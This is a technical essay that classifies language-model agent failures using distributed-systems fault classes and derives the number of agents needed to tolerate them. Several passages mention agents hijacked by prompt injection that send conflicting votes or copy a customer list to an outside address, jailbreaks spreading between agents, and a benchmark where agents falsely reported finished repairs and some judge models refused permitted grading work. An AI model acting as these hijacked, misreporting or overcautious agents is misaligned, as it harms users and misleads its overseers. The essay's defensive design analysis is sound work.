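# Language-model agent failures and the classical fault classes: hallucination, manipulation and compromise

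## The classical fault classes and what protocols assume about them

Distributed computing studies programs that run on several machines at once and coordinate by sending messages. Much of the field is about keeping the whole system correct when machines break or messages go missing. The designer specifies how a broken part may behave and how many parts may break, then proves that a protocol (the rules for who sends what to whom, and when to act on it) does its job within those limits. Researchers call the assumption about behaviour a fault model, and they group fault models into fault classes. A proof for one class gives no assurance if a part fails in a way the class doesn't include.

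Groups of language-model agents raise the same problem. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that feeds the model context, runs its tools, holds cryptographic keys, and signs and sends messages. When four agents vote on whether to merge a code change, any of them may fail in ways that the literature on flight computers and databases has not named. A hallucination is a false or unsupported output that an agent presents as correct, with no attacker involved. A jailbroken agent has dropped restrictions that its training or instructions imposed, because of something in its input. A hijacked agent pursues an attacker's task, which reached it through injected instructions or a compromised tool, memory, key or model. Whether these failures need different protocols depends on which fault class each falls into, and the classes have stricter definitions than their everyday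 names suggest.

The best-known class, the Byzantine fault, came out of aircraft control. The designers of the SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) system had to keep several clocks in step even if one was faulty. According to *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993), they would ignore a clock behaviour only if they could prove it sufficiently improbable. They therefore assumed nothing about how a faulty clock would behave, and found that masking one takes at least three good clocks. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) extended the result from clocks to any value that processors need to share. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that, until then, people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one fault.

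### Process, specification, fault, error, failure

*Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) models a distributed system as a finite set of processes. Each process has a local state, which consists of the current values of its variables, and a local algorithm that changes the state one step at a time. A step may be an internal computation, sending a message or receiving one. An agent's local state would include the text in the model's context window, any memory files and the harness's variables.

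A specification defines which runs of the system are correct. Its safety part requires that some bad event never happens, and its liveness part requires that some good event eventually does. In Gärtner's example of a road junction, safety means that no two lights ever show green together, and liveness means that every waiting car eventually gets to cross. For agents voting on a code change, safety would mean that no two correct agents ever record different decisions, and liveness that every correct agent eventually records one. A safety violation happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone, whereas a liveness violation can't be identified at any particular moment, because the decision might still come. Agents that never decide anything satisfy safety but not liveness, so a protocol has to guarantee both.

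The words for what goes wrong are less settled. Gärtner cites a complaint by the computer scientist Flaviu Cristian that one person's failure is another's fault and a third person's error. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the most careful definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never cause a failure.

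Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain from fault to error to failure that applies to components of any kind. Suppose training has left a model with the wrong release date for a software library. This is a dormant fault. A question about the library activates it and puts the false date in the agent's draft, which is an error. The agent can still avoid a failure by looking up the date and correcting the draft. If it sends the draft uncorrected, it has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the agent that receives the message, where it may cause a new error.

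They also define failure by what the system should do, not only by its written specification. A system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification was bad, and people may recognise the failure only by its consequences. This hardly ever matters for an adder circuit, but it matters a good deal for an agent asked to "summarise the main risks". Two competent people may disagree on whether a given summary is a failure, and no fault class applies until they have settled that.

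### The ladder of classes

According to Cristian's *Understanding Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (1991), a fault-tolerant system either has a well-defined failure behaviour when its components fail or masks their failures from its users. Both approaches require a description of how the components fail. Barborak and colleagues order such descriptions from most to least restricted, using definitions of omission and timing faults from earlier work by Cristian and others.

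In a fail-stop fault, the most restricted class, a component halts and the others can detect that it has. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, adds that it halts before any erroneous change could become visible, and that part of its storage survives for the others to read. An agent fails this way if its harness runs out of credit with the model provider, posts a notice to the group and leaves the work log on a shared disk. Without the notice, this would be a crash fault, in which a component halts or loses its internal state and its peers simply receive no further messages. An agent also crashes if the operating system kills its process halfway through a task.

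In an omission fault, the component keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2024) notes that the affected party is not aware of the fault, which fits agents rather well. For example, a harness that trims an overlong context may delete another agent's message before the model has read it, and the agent then votes as though the message had never come. Timing faults are a broader class that covers any task a component completes too early, too late or never. An agent is late if it is still reasoning when the vote closes, and early if it answers before its search tool has returned anything.

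All of these faults concern whether and when a message arrives. The incorrect computation fault is the first to concern the message's content. A component with this fault receives correct inputs and produces a wrong result, as when an agent reads a correct spreadsheet and reports a wrong total to everybody. An agent that faithfully repeats a false figure from a forged web page has computed correctly on bad inputs, so the fault lies upstream. The wrong result must also look the same to all observers, which is the reason Barborak and colleagues give for placing this class strictly inside the Byzantine one.

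A component with an authenticated Byzantine fault can behave in any way, except that it cannot alter an authenticated message undetected. For example, a hijacked agent might send one reviewer "tests pass" and another "tests fail", and coordinate its votes with a second hijacked agent. If every harness signs its messages and the attacker lacks the uncompromised agents' keys, the hijacked agent cannot change those agents' votes undetected when relaying them. Without signatures it can, and the fault then belongs to the full Byzantine class, which Barborak and colleagues define as "every fault possible in the system model".

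Each class contains the ones before it. A fail-stop fault is a crash that other processes are notified of, a crash is the omission of every message from some moment onwards, and an omitted message is one that arrives infinitely late. Timing faults fit less naturally into the class of incorrect computation faults. Barborak and colleagues include them by counting a miscalculation in time as a miscalculation, so a right answer at the wrong time belongs to the class. Removing the timing faults leaves value failures in the ordinary sense, which are answers that arrive on time and in the right form but are wrong.

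Because the fault classes are nested, a protocol that tolerates a higher class also tolerates the lower ones. A proof that a protocol works whatever a Byzantine component does also covers a component that merely stops, since stopping is one of the things a Byzantine component might do. The converse does not hold, because a protocol that treats every message it receives as true may tolerate any number of silent components and still fail when one component sends a false message. Even for the lower classes, the protocol provides only its original guarantee, and only up to the number of faulty components it allows. If the guarantee is that all correct agents reach the same answer, that answer may well be wrong.

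Popular accounts often leave out the incorrect computation class. Videla (2013), in *Failure modes in distributed systems*, lists fail-stop, crash, omission and performance failures (his term for timing), followed by two Byzantine classes. He counts the Byzantine classes as value failures that different users may perceive differently, and the rest as timing failures that everyone perceives alike. The agent with the wrong total has a value failure that everyone perceives alike, so his scheme can only class it as Byzantine. A table in lecture slides from oudalab does cover this case, listing a response failure alongside crash, omission and timing, with a wrong value as one of its forms.

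The missing class matters in practice because different tests catch different faults. Time-outs and timestamps reveal timing faults and every class below them, but not a wrong total that arrives on time. Detecting that requires comparing the answer with another answer to the same question. Barborak and colleagues point out that this comparison can also miss faults, since two faulty processors may report the same incorrect result.

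### Two meanings of "Byzantine"

Barborak and colleagues define a Byzantine fault as any fault at all. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, likewise allows a component "arbitrary and malicious behavior", including collusion with other faulty components. Avižienis and colleagues use the word more narrowly, only for inconsistent failures, which users perceive differently, so that some may even see correct service. All users perceive a consistent failure identically.

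The typical inconsistent failure is equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages to different recipients when the protocol requires the same message for all. An agent that tells everyone the same falsehood, even a malicious one, is Byzantine in the wide sense but not the narrow one. Equivocation can also happen without malice. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a harness that queries the model separately for each recipient may send incompatible answers even when there is no attacker and the software is working correctly. Generating the answer once and sending identical copies removes this source of equivocation.

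The protocol bounds below use the wide sense. Equivocation is nevertheless what makes them expensive, as the derivations show.

### Sorting faults by cause

The ladder sorts failures by what other components can observe. Avižienis and colleagues have a separate scheme that sorts faults by cause, using eight questions. They ask whether a fault arose during development or use, lies inside or outside the system boundary, was produced by nature or people, affects hardware or software, and is permanent or transient. They also ask whether the objective was malicious, whether the act was deliberate, and whether it was an accident or a matter of incompetence. The answers would allow 256 combinations, of which they keep 31 as likely.

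A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces to cause harm by stopping a service, gaining access to confidential information or improperly modifying the system. A fault can be deliberate without being malicious, as when an operator knowingly breaks a procedure to get through an emergency, without realising the damage this may do.

Hallucination is fairly easy to classify. Its cause is internal, mostly dates from development, and is neither malicious nor deliberate. Hijacking involves two faults. Avižienis and colleagues observe that an external fault usually needs a vulnerability, an existing internal fault that lets it do harm. When a sentence planted on a web page takes over an agent, the sentence is the malicious external fault. The vulnerability, which nobody need have intended, is the model's tendency to follow instructions in text it should treat as data. A jailbreak also combines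 an external fault with a vulnerability, but the person typing may be a curious user who means no harm, so the external fault is deliberate but not necessarily malicious. An agent that deceives its peers when no person set it up to do so is harder to classify, because the scheme sorts human-made faults by the objective of the system's developers or the people who interact with it.

A fault's behaviour and its cause vary independently. A crash may come from a power cut or from an attack meant to shut the agent down. A wrong total may come from an arithmetic error or from a hijacker's instructions, and the agent's messages could be identical in both cases. A protocol that counts matching votes uses only the messages, so the cause does not affect the count. Counting votes also cannot mask every harm. A hijacked agent could vote correctly throughout while copying a customer list to an outside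 address.

The cause of faults does affect how many failures to expect at once. Avižienis and colleagues separate independent faults, which have different causes, from related faults, which share one. They note that related faults generally produce similar errors, which the detection mechanism in use cannot tell apart. Four agents that run on the same model share any falsehood it learned in training. A designer who assumes that at most one of the four will answer wrongly then underestimates how many can fail together, even though "incorrect computation" was the right class. Avižienis and colleagues call this a lack of failure independence coverage. A design lacks failure mode coverage when components do not behave as assumed, for instance when one that was expected to fail silently sends false information instead. The first problem calls for more varied agents, and the second for a protocol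 that handles a higher fault class.

### Three bounds for one faulty agent

Let n be the number of agents and f the largest number that may be faulty. The quorum, q, is the number of matching votes a protocol requires before it acts. Consensus means that every correct agent decides on the same value.

Take crashes first. Up to f agents may never answer, so a protocol that waits for more than n − f votes can wait for ever. Liveness therefore requires q ≤ n − f. For safety, any two quorums must have at least one agent in common, since otherwise one group could decide to merge the change and another, out of contact with it, could decide to reject. Two groups of size q drawn from n agents share at least 2q − n members, so the requirement is 2q − n ≥ 1. Putting in the largest permitted quorum, q = n − f, gives

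2(n − f) − n ≥ 1, that is, n ≥ 2f + 1.

Tolerating one crash (f = 1) requires three agents and a quorum of two. If A and B decide to merge and A then crashes, any later quorum must be B and C, and B has a record of the decision. With only two agents, the quorum would have to be one, and each agent could decide on its own if the network were slow. This reasoning doesn't depend on signatures, because a crashed agent sends nothing false.

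Crash-tolerant protocols do make an assumption about time. In a synchronous system, where message delays have a known upper limit, a time-out distinguishes a dead agent from a slow one, and f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f crashes. In a fully asynchronous system, delays have no limit, and Barborak and colleagues report a 1985 proof by Fischer and others that no deterministic consensus protocol can then be guaranteed to finish if even one processor may crash. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) studies systems in which a limit on delays exists but is unknown, or holds only from some unknown moment on. The figure of 2f + 1 agents applies to these systems, where the protocol stays safe however slow the network is and reaches a decision once the delays settle down. According to Cristian and Fetzer (1999), most published research on asynchronous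 systems uses a model in which processes can fail only by crashing.

If agents may return wrong answers, a single component that everyone trusts can collect the answers and take the majority. In the worst case, all f faulty agents give the same wrong answer. The correct answers outnumber them if n − f > f, so again n ≥ 2f + 1, and three agents are enough for f = 1. Schneider prescribes this majority vote for replicated services. It works even when the faulty replicas are Byzantine, because with only one recipient they can't send different answers to different recipients. The voter needs no time limit, since it can act as soon as it has f + 1 identical answers, at least one of which must come from a correct agent. It also needs no signatures if it can tell which agent sent which answer.

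Schneider's conditions are harder for agents to meet than for the programs he had in mind. Each failure must affect only one replica, and all replicas must start in the same state, process the same requests in the same order, and produce outputs that depend only on those requests. A language model that samples its words breaks the last condition, and two correct answers in different words will not match unless the voter has a rule for treating them as equivalent. Getting the same request to every replica is itself an agreement problem if the sender might send different requests to different replicas, and the figure of 2f + 1 holds only if that problem is already solved.

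A trusted voter is also a single point of failure. Barborak and colleagues note that this is harmless when only one process uses the result, because that process can count the votes itself and the voting then fails exactly when the process does. When several processes need the result and must stay consistent, the voting has to be distributed among them, and equivocation becomes possible.

For Byzantine consensus the liveness condition is the same as before, q ≤ n − f, because a Byzantine agent may choose silence. The overlap between quorums has to be larger. An agent that belongs to both quorums is no safeguard if it votes to merge in one and to reject in the other, and up to f agents may do just that. The overlap must therefore contain at least one agent beyond the f faulty ones, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1. With q = n − f,

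2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, that is, n ≥ 3f + 1.

For f = 1, there are four agents and a quorum of three. Any two quorums share at least two agents, and at least one of those is honest and will not vote both ways. With three agents and a quorum of two, two quorums could share only the equivocator. If A is the equivocator, A and B can decide to merge while A and C decide to reject, and both decisions have the required votes. This again assumes partial synchrony, and receivers must be able to identify senders. Signatures do not reduce the number of agents required, because the equivocator can sign both votes with its valid key.

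Pease and colleagues reached the same figure in a different way for synchronous systems without signatures. Barborak and colleagues work through the Pease procedure for four processors, one of which, A, is faulty. In the first round, every processor sends its value to the other three, and in the second, every processor forwards what it has received. B then has three reports of A's value, one directly from A and one each through C and D. If two of them match, B adopts that value, and otherwise it uses a default. If A sends "merge" to B and C but "reject" to D, B and C each have two reports of "merge" and one of "reject". D has "reject" from A and "merge" from both B and C, so all three honest processors settle on "merge". With only three processors, B would have one report of "merge" from A and one of "reject" through C, and could not tell whether A had sent different values or C had misreported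 what A sent.

Signatures settle that last question, since C cannot forge A's signature on a message that A never sent. With signatures, Pease and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any number of faulty processors. Lamport's note on the same paper gives a more cautious figure of 2f + 1. The figures probably differ because agreeing on what one sender said is easier than reaching a joint decision that reflects the honest participants' own values, which requires an honest majority. Both improvements depend on synchrony, because B has to know how long to wait for evidence that C may be forwarding. Without a known limit on delays, the figure goes back to 3f + 1.

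| Task | Faults | Agents for f = 1 | Timing | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Crash | 3 (2f + 1), quorum of 2 | Partial synchrony | Not needed |
| Majority through one trusted voter | Wrong outputs | 3 (2f + 1), 2 matching answers | No limit on delays needed | Not needed if the voter can identify senders |
| Consensus | Byzantine | 4 (3f + 1), quorum of 3 | Partial synchrony | Do not lower the number |
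| Agreement on one sender's value | Byzantine | 4 (3f + 1), two rounds | Synchronous | Remove the limit on faulty agents |

Designs that budget separately for silent agents and lying ones fall between these figures.

How much to assume about faults is a matter of judgement. Schneider recommends tolerating Byzantine failures where lives depend on the system, because any narrower assumption may turn out false, and considers fail-stop sufficient for most other applications. Barborak and colleagues call the unrestricted adversary the safest model, but say it takes many resources to tolerate and warn that algorithms built only for it can be impractical. They also list four restrictions that even this adversary works under, taken from a 1985 paper by Chor and Coan: it may corrupt fewer than a third of the processors, the network is reliable, it cannot predict random events, and it must respect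 the system's timing. A single web page that hijacks every agent that reads it can corrupt a third or more of a system's agents at once, which breaks the first restriction. A protocol for Byzantine faults then guarantees no more than a protocol for crashes does.

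## Where published work places agent failures

Researchers who apply the classical fault classes to language-model agents disagree about whether hallucination is a crash fault, a Byzantine fault, or a new class of fault. The label affects the cost of a system, because tolerating one wrong answer may require three agents under one label and four under another.

### Wrong answers as crash faults

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for office work such as reconciling invoices and routing customer complaints. It divides a job into small steps and gives each step to several agents at once (five by default), which can run on different models. A central program called the Voting Judge then picks an answer. It turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose embeddings are close together, so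 that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer. If the largest group holds at least 60 per cent of the answers, a language model selects the best one from that group. Otherwise the Judge requests more answers, up to thirteen in all.

Patel and colleagues treat model errors as crash faults because such errors are "incorrect but not adversarial". They conclude that 2f + 1 agents can tolerate f errors, whereas Byzantine faults would require 3f + 1. The figure is correct for their design, but classifying the errors as crashes does not justify it. A crashed agent sends nothing, so if every failure were a crash, the Judge could accept the first answer to arrive, and two agents would be enough to tolerate one failure. The design needs a majority vote only because agents can send false answers.

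A real crash-tolerant protocol would not handle false answers either. Patel and colleagues cite Raft, in which a group of machines elects a leader and copies the leader's entries into their own logs. Three agents running Raft can keep working if one crashes. But if the leader hallucinates, the other two copy the hallucination, and Raft has still met its guarantee.

The 2f + 1 bound comes from majority voting through one trusted recipient, here the Judge, and covers malicious answers as well as honest mistakes. It holds only if the correct answers are grouped together. Grouping by embedding might separate two correct answers that differ in wording, or join two contract summaries that differ only by a "not".

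The absence of malice bears on a different question, which is how many agents fail in the same way. Patel and colleagues assume that agents err independently and seldom hit on the same wrong answer. They also give a formula for correlated errors. Let p be the error rate of one agent, P the error rate of the vote when errors are independent, and ρ the correlation between two agents' errors. The error rate of the whole system is then at most

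(1 − ρ)P + ρp.

They report a ρ of about 0.08 for models from different families and use p = 0.05. The second term is then 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, so the formula permits 4,000 errors per million, whereas they report 3.4. They also state that eleven agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the 3.4 target. Solving their formula gives no tolerable correlation for eleven agents and about 0.00005 for thirteen, so they probably made an algebra error. They concede that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

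### Wrong answers as Byzantine faults

AgentiCraft, a software library of formal methods for systems of agents, puts hallucination at the other end of the ladder. Its documentation page *Complexity & Fault Models* matches four agent failures to classical fault classes. Hallucination and prompt injection (outside input that overrides an agent's instructions) count as Byzantine. Non-determinism, where the same input produces different outputs, counts as omission. Context overflow, where the input is too long for the model, counts as crash-recovery, a crash after which the process may restart with its stored data intact.

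The page classifies hallucination as Byzantine because nobody can tell the wrong output from a correct one without outside verification. But that is equally true of incorrect computation faults, a narrower class in which the agent sends everyone the same wrong answer. Treating such an agent as Byzantine is safe, but the designer then adds unnecessary protection against equivocation. Prompt injection fits the Byzantine label better, because an attacker chooses the instructions and may choose any behaviour that the harness allows.

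The other two analogies hold only in some cases. A non-deterministic agent still sends an output, so a time-out would not detect the fault. The fault resembles omission only when a program counts matching answers, because an answer that matches no other adds as little to the count as a missing one. Context overflow fits crash-recovery if the model provider rejects the long input and the harness tries again with a shorter one. But AgentiCraft also lists truncation as a possible result, and an agent that has read only part of a document may well send a wrong answer on time.

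AgentiCraft's figures have a similar problem. The page gives the Byzantine bound as n ≥ 3f + 1, which means four agents for one fault and seven for two. It then applies the bound to hallucination, where it "translates to requiring at least 3 agents" to detect one hallucinating agent by majority vote. But three is 2f + 1, the bound when a trusted voter counts the votes. Four agents are necessary if they must reach a joint decision among themselves and one of them may equivocate. Detection alone needs only two agents, because if they disagree about a sum, at least one is wrong. A third is necessary only to outvote the wrong one.

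*Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns medical agents that share their reasoning with one another, calls hallucination a novel form of the Byzantine problem because hallucinations are plausible, similar agents may share them, and the clinical harm may be hard to reverse. Plausibility is not new, since a Byzantine component can already produce convincing false output, and the severity of the harm does not affect the fault class. Shared errors are more serious because, although Byzantine proofs do not need faults to be independent, a designer who assumes independence will set the limit on the number of faults too low.

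Published work uses "Byzantine" for both accidents and attacks. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) studies agents that spread secrets by calling one another in pairs, and applies the word to agents that are randomly incorrect rather than malicious. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Byzantine agents try to disrupt or bias a group that is settling on a number. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) associates Byzantine behaviour with peers that an attacker has compromised. A claim to tolerate one Byzantine agent would therefore mean different things in these three works.

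In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) use "Byzantine" for both accidents and attacks, but distinguish "faulty" agents from "adversarial" ones. A faulty agent follows the protocol but gives incorrect or noisy answers because of internal errors, limited capability or uncertainty. An adversarial agent does not follow the protocol, and may give wrong answers or tell different neighbours different things. Lee and colleagues call every agent that isn't adversarial "honest", so an agent that hallucinates is both honest and Byzantine. They describe faulty agents as only temporarily Byzantine, since further rounds of discussion may correct them.

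The distinction is useful, but it mixes behaviour with cause. Lee and colleagues would call an agent adversarial if it deliberately sent the same false answer to all its neighbours, on time and in the right form. An agent that made an honest mistake could send identical messages. Their fault limit, F, also covers both kinds of agent together.

Their definition also makes an agent Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in any round. They count the stronger models as reliable in their tests, but these models got about a fifth of one set of mathematics problems wrong before any discussion. On the problems they got wrong, the stronger models were also Byzantine by this definition, so the number of Byzantine agents could exceed F.

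### A separate class for errors that follow the protocol

He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, treat such mistakes as a separate class of fault. In their example, someone asks to give a software account write access to a live system that it can currently only read. Several agents review the request using the same evidence. Each follows the protocol: it proves its identity, replies in time, signs the right message and does not equivocate. A quorum approves the request, and the change breaches a boundary meant to isolate the system's controls.

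He and Yu call this an epistemic fault: a wrong judgement by an agent that remains authenticated, responsive, non-equivocating and compliant with the protocol. The agent may approve an invalid change, reject a valid one, misclassify what a change would do, or abstain when the protocol needs its vote. Epistemic faults are coherent when several agents converge on the same wrong judgement. They are dispersive when the errors scatter, so that no wrong decision reaches a quorum, though the right decision may not reach one either.

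The table below summarizes He and Yu's comparison with older fault classes. "Benign" faults reduce the number of usable votes without adding false ones. Agents in every row can authenticate their messages, since even a Byzantine agent may hold a valid key.

| Fault | Follows the protocol | May equivocate | May approve something invalid | Threatens agreement | Threatens validity of the decision | Threatens liveness |
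|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crash or omission | Depends | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Benign | Depends | No | No | No | No | Depends |
| Epistemic (general) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |
| Epistemic, coherent | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Depends |
| Epistemic, dispersive | Yes | No | Depends | No | Depends | Yes |

Agreement here means that correct agents never record different decisions. Epistemic faults do not threaten agreement, because an agent that never equivocates cannot cast conflicting votes. The agents may still all record the same bad decision.

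He and Yu also consider the Basilic protocol's earlier fault model, which divides faults into Byzantine, deceitful and benign. They argue that an epistemic fault need not be deceitful, because other agents may see no breach of the protocol, and need not be benign, because it can lead to an invalid decision. They accept that treating epistemic faults as Byzantine is safe, but doing so loses the distinction between errors that produce a wrong decision and errors that only block a right one.

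He and Yu's table has no row for incorrect computation, an older fault class that fits an agent that misjudges sound evidence and sends everyone the same verdict very well. Their epistemic fault is broader in two ways. It includes wrong verdicts based on poisoned evidence, where the older scheme would place the fault with whoever supplied the evidence. It also includes time-outs, which they count as dispersive epistemic faults even though their definition requires the agent to be responsive. "Omission" or "timing failure" describes a time-out better. Their emphasis on coherent errors, which they trace to shared models, prompts, evidence, tools and providers, is more original.

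*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) divides agent failures more finely, into seven classes. Five are crashes, outdated evidence, models that diverge on the same input, mistakes by the program or agent that checks an action, and failures in the outside world that force the system to undo an action. The other two are hallucinated premises, which have no support in the agents' shared log, and poisoned beliefs, which one agent has recorded and passed on. These two resemble the error and the failure in the chain that Avižienis and colleagues describe. A single false statement can belong first to one class and then to the other, so a designer who set a separate limit for each could count the same mistake twice.

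### Two specifications

These placements conflict largely because an agent must meet two specifications. The protocol specification requires it to reply, sign its messages and not equivocate, while the task specification requires it to be right. The agent provides one service to its peers and another to the person who set the task, and it can fail at either while succeeding at the other.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) illustrates the gap with an agent that proposes a command to delete all the active backups. A consensus protocol would copy the command to every machine and commit it, destroying the data without breaking any of the protocol's rules. Now suppose that four agents must first vote on this command, and that the right verdict is "reject". One of them might behave in any of these ways:

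| | Meets the task specification | Breaks the task specification |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the protocol specification** | Signs "reject" and sends it to everyone in time | Mistakes the backups for old copies, signs "approve" and sends it to everyone in time |
| **Breaks the protocol specification** | Reaches the verdict "reject" but sends it after the vote has closed | Follows an attacker's instructions and sends "approve" to two peers and "reject" to the third |

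An ordinary hallucination belongs in the top-right cell. A hijacked agent can belong there too, if its attacker only wants the command approved and doesn't need the agent to equivocate.

Patel and colleagues use the task specification to identify errors, but name those errors after a failure of the protocol specification. AgentiCraft uses the task specification to judge hallucination and mostly the protocol specification to judge context overflow. Lee and colleagues compare an agent with "ideal behavior", which combines the two specifications, so an agent that breaks either one is Byzantine. He and Yu keep the two specifications separate. Their epistemic fault, apart from time-outs, corresponds to the top-right cell.

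The same confusion affects *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which goes too far in saying that the guarantees of classical Byzantine fault-tolerance protocols do not apply to networks of language-model agents. Its reason is that the protocols assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour, which language models lack. But the proofs assume nothing about how faulty agents behave, and they require correct agents only to follow the protocol. Four harnesses can agree on a signed message even if the model that composed it is nondeterministic.

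Determinism matters when each replica must execute the agreed command and end in the same state. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) is more precise here because it connects this requirement to replicated state machines. The survey's better objection is that the number of compromised agents may grow while the system is running and exceed the protocol's limit, for example as a jailbreak spreads between agents.

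### Where the agent ends

Even if everyone agrees on the specification, the fault class depends on what counts as a single component. A model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it can give a wrong answer, a late one or none, but it cannot sign conflicting votes because it has no keys and no peers.

If the component includes the harness, every fault class is possible, and the harness may change one kind of failure into another. Suppose the model writes a function that does not work. If the harness runs the tests first and sends nothing when they fail, the model's value failure becomes an omission by the agent. If the harness instead sends a signed abstention, and the protocol permits abstentions, the agent has not broken the protocol. The harness can also add a failure. If it queries the model separately for each recipient, the agent may send them conflicting answers, which is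 equivocation.

A wider boundary would include the provider, the company that runs the model. Four agents that call the same provider would then count as one component with four identities. An outage stops all four, and He and Yu warn that an unannounced update to a model can introduce hidden errors that several agents share. Either event may cause several faults at once, but a protocol for four agents tolerates only one.

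The boundary around model and harness is better for choosing a fault class, because an agent's peers receive only what its harness sends. The provider boundary is more useful for estimating how many agents may fail together. Patel and colleagues, for instance, ran their tests on three models from three companies. If the system spreads thirteen answers as evenly as possible, one model supplies five and the others four each. A failure that affects every answer from one model leaves at least eight correct answers, enough to win the vote. If two models fail in the same way, they supply at least eight wrong answers, and the wrong answer wins. The design therefore appears to tolerate six faulty answers but only one faulty provider.

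## Crash, omission and timing failures in agents

Crash, omission and timing failures, in which a message never arrives or arrives at the wrong time, are the lowest classes in the fault hierarchy. Agents can fail this way for more reasons than a database server can. An agent may run out of context, credit or time, decline the request, or keep working without reporting a result. The failure's class often depends on how the harness handles the problem.

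| Event | Class, as the other agents see it | What a time-out detects |
|---|---|---|
| Provider rejects an overlong input | Omission, repeated until something shortens the input | The missing answer |
| Harness cuts an overlong input without notice | Omission on the receiving side, often followed by a value failure | Nothing |
| Provider outage | Omission if it passes, crash if it does not, for every agent on that provider | The missing answers, but not their common cause |
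| Rate limit | Timing failure if a retry succeeds after the deadline, omission if none does | The missed deadline |
| Tool time-out | No failure if the agent finds another way, otherwise a late, missing or wrong answer | Only a late or missing answer |
| Refusal | Omission | Nothing, because the refusal arrives on time |
| Abstention | Omission with notice | Nothing, because the abstention arrives on time |
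| Endless loop | Omission | The missing answer, unless signs of life reset the clock |
| Run that never declares completion | Omission of the final report | The missing report, but not whether the work is done |

### Outages, limits and refusals

When an agent's input overflows the context window, the provider may reject the request or the harness may trim the input. A time-out detects the rejection but not the trimming, because an agent with trimmed input still answers on time.

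Agents can prolong a provider outage by retrying. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 agents against a simulated provider that failed briefly. All 100 retried at the same fixed interval, so each wave of retries exceeded the rate limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The remedy is to lengthen the interval after each failure and add a random delay, which spreads the retries out.

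A rate limit caps how many requests a customer may send in a given period. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, separates soft limits, which a later retry can get past, from hard ones such as a suspended account. A soft limit delays the agent, while a hard limit in effect crashes it, and the agent may not be able to tell from the error message which one it has hit. Pandey and Singh describe a bug in a gateway, a program that passes requests on to several providers. The gateway kept a count of requests in progress but did not subtract some that had ended in an error. When the count reached the limit, the gateway began rejecting every new request with what looked like a temporary error, although no requests were in progress and waiting could not help.

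A refusal contains no verdict, so a program that counts votes has to treat it as a missing vote. This makes the refusal an omission, but only if the program recognises it. A program that only searches the reply for the word "approve" might count "I can't approve or reject this" as a vote in favour.

An abstention leaves the group without a vote, just as a refusal does, but the agent sends it in a form that the protocol defines, so nobody has to keep waiting. An agent should refuse a harmful request, and it should abstain when it has no evidence. Since the vote is missing even when the agent is right to decline, the limit on silent agents has to cover those that may decline as well as those that may crash.

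Different models can also refuse the same tasks. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had ten models repair broken web applications in 3,000 runs, then asked four models to judge whether each run showed signs of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge 696 runs, Claude Opus 5 refused 138, GPT-6 Astra refused 11 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. All four judged 2,272 runs. These totals imply that Opus 5.5 also refused more than 100 of the 138 runs that Opus 5 refused. If their refusals had been independent, the overlap would have been about 32. A panel of these four judges with a quorum of three can tolerate one missing vote, but it could not have decided the runs that both Opus models refused.

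### What a time-out can and cannot detect

A time-out shows that no answer came before a chosen deadline, but not why. Cristian and Fetzer (1999), in *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model*, note that a process without a clock cannot distinguish a crashed peer from a very slow one. They add that a service which promises no response time becomes "timed" in practice once its user sets a time-out to decide whether it has failed. The deadline then determines what counts as a failure, so an agent with a ten-minute limit has failed even if it would have delivered the right verdict in the eleventh minute.

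Setting the deadline is hard because agents vary so much in how long they take. In Incident-Arena, each agent had an hour and a step budget, and was supposed to declare when it had finished. The median run reached its first correct action after 3.3 minutes, but 325 of the 3,000 runs (11 per cent) used up the hour or the step budget without declaring anything. Eight of these had repaired the system. The other 317 made up about a sixth of all failures.

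Undeclared failures made up roughly 3 per cent of runs for Claude Fable 5.1, 13 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 31 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3. Fu and colleagues attribute Muse Spark's figure to a lack of capacity at its provider, whereas the GPT-6 models ran out of time. GPT-6 Astra still had the highest success rate of the ten models. Designers therefore cannot use a model's general ability to estimate how many agents may fall silent, and have to measure each model together with its provider and time limit.

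Agents also reported that they had finished while the service was still outside its normal limits, which happened in 756 failed runs. Such a report was premature, a timing failure, if the service only needed more time, for example to drain a queue, but false, a value failure, if damage left by the fault would have kept the service outside its limits indefinitely. Fu and colleagues examined 340 runs in which the agent had made every change in the reference solution and failed only because the service had not recovered. Most of these services did not recover during the three minutes of grading, so most of the reports were probably false, although three minutes is too short to rule out a slow recovery.

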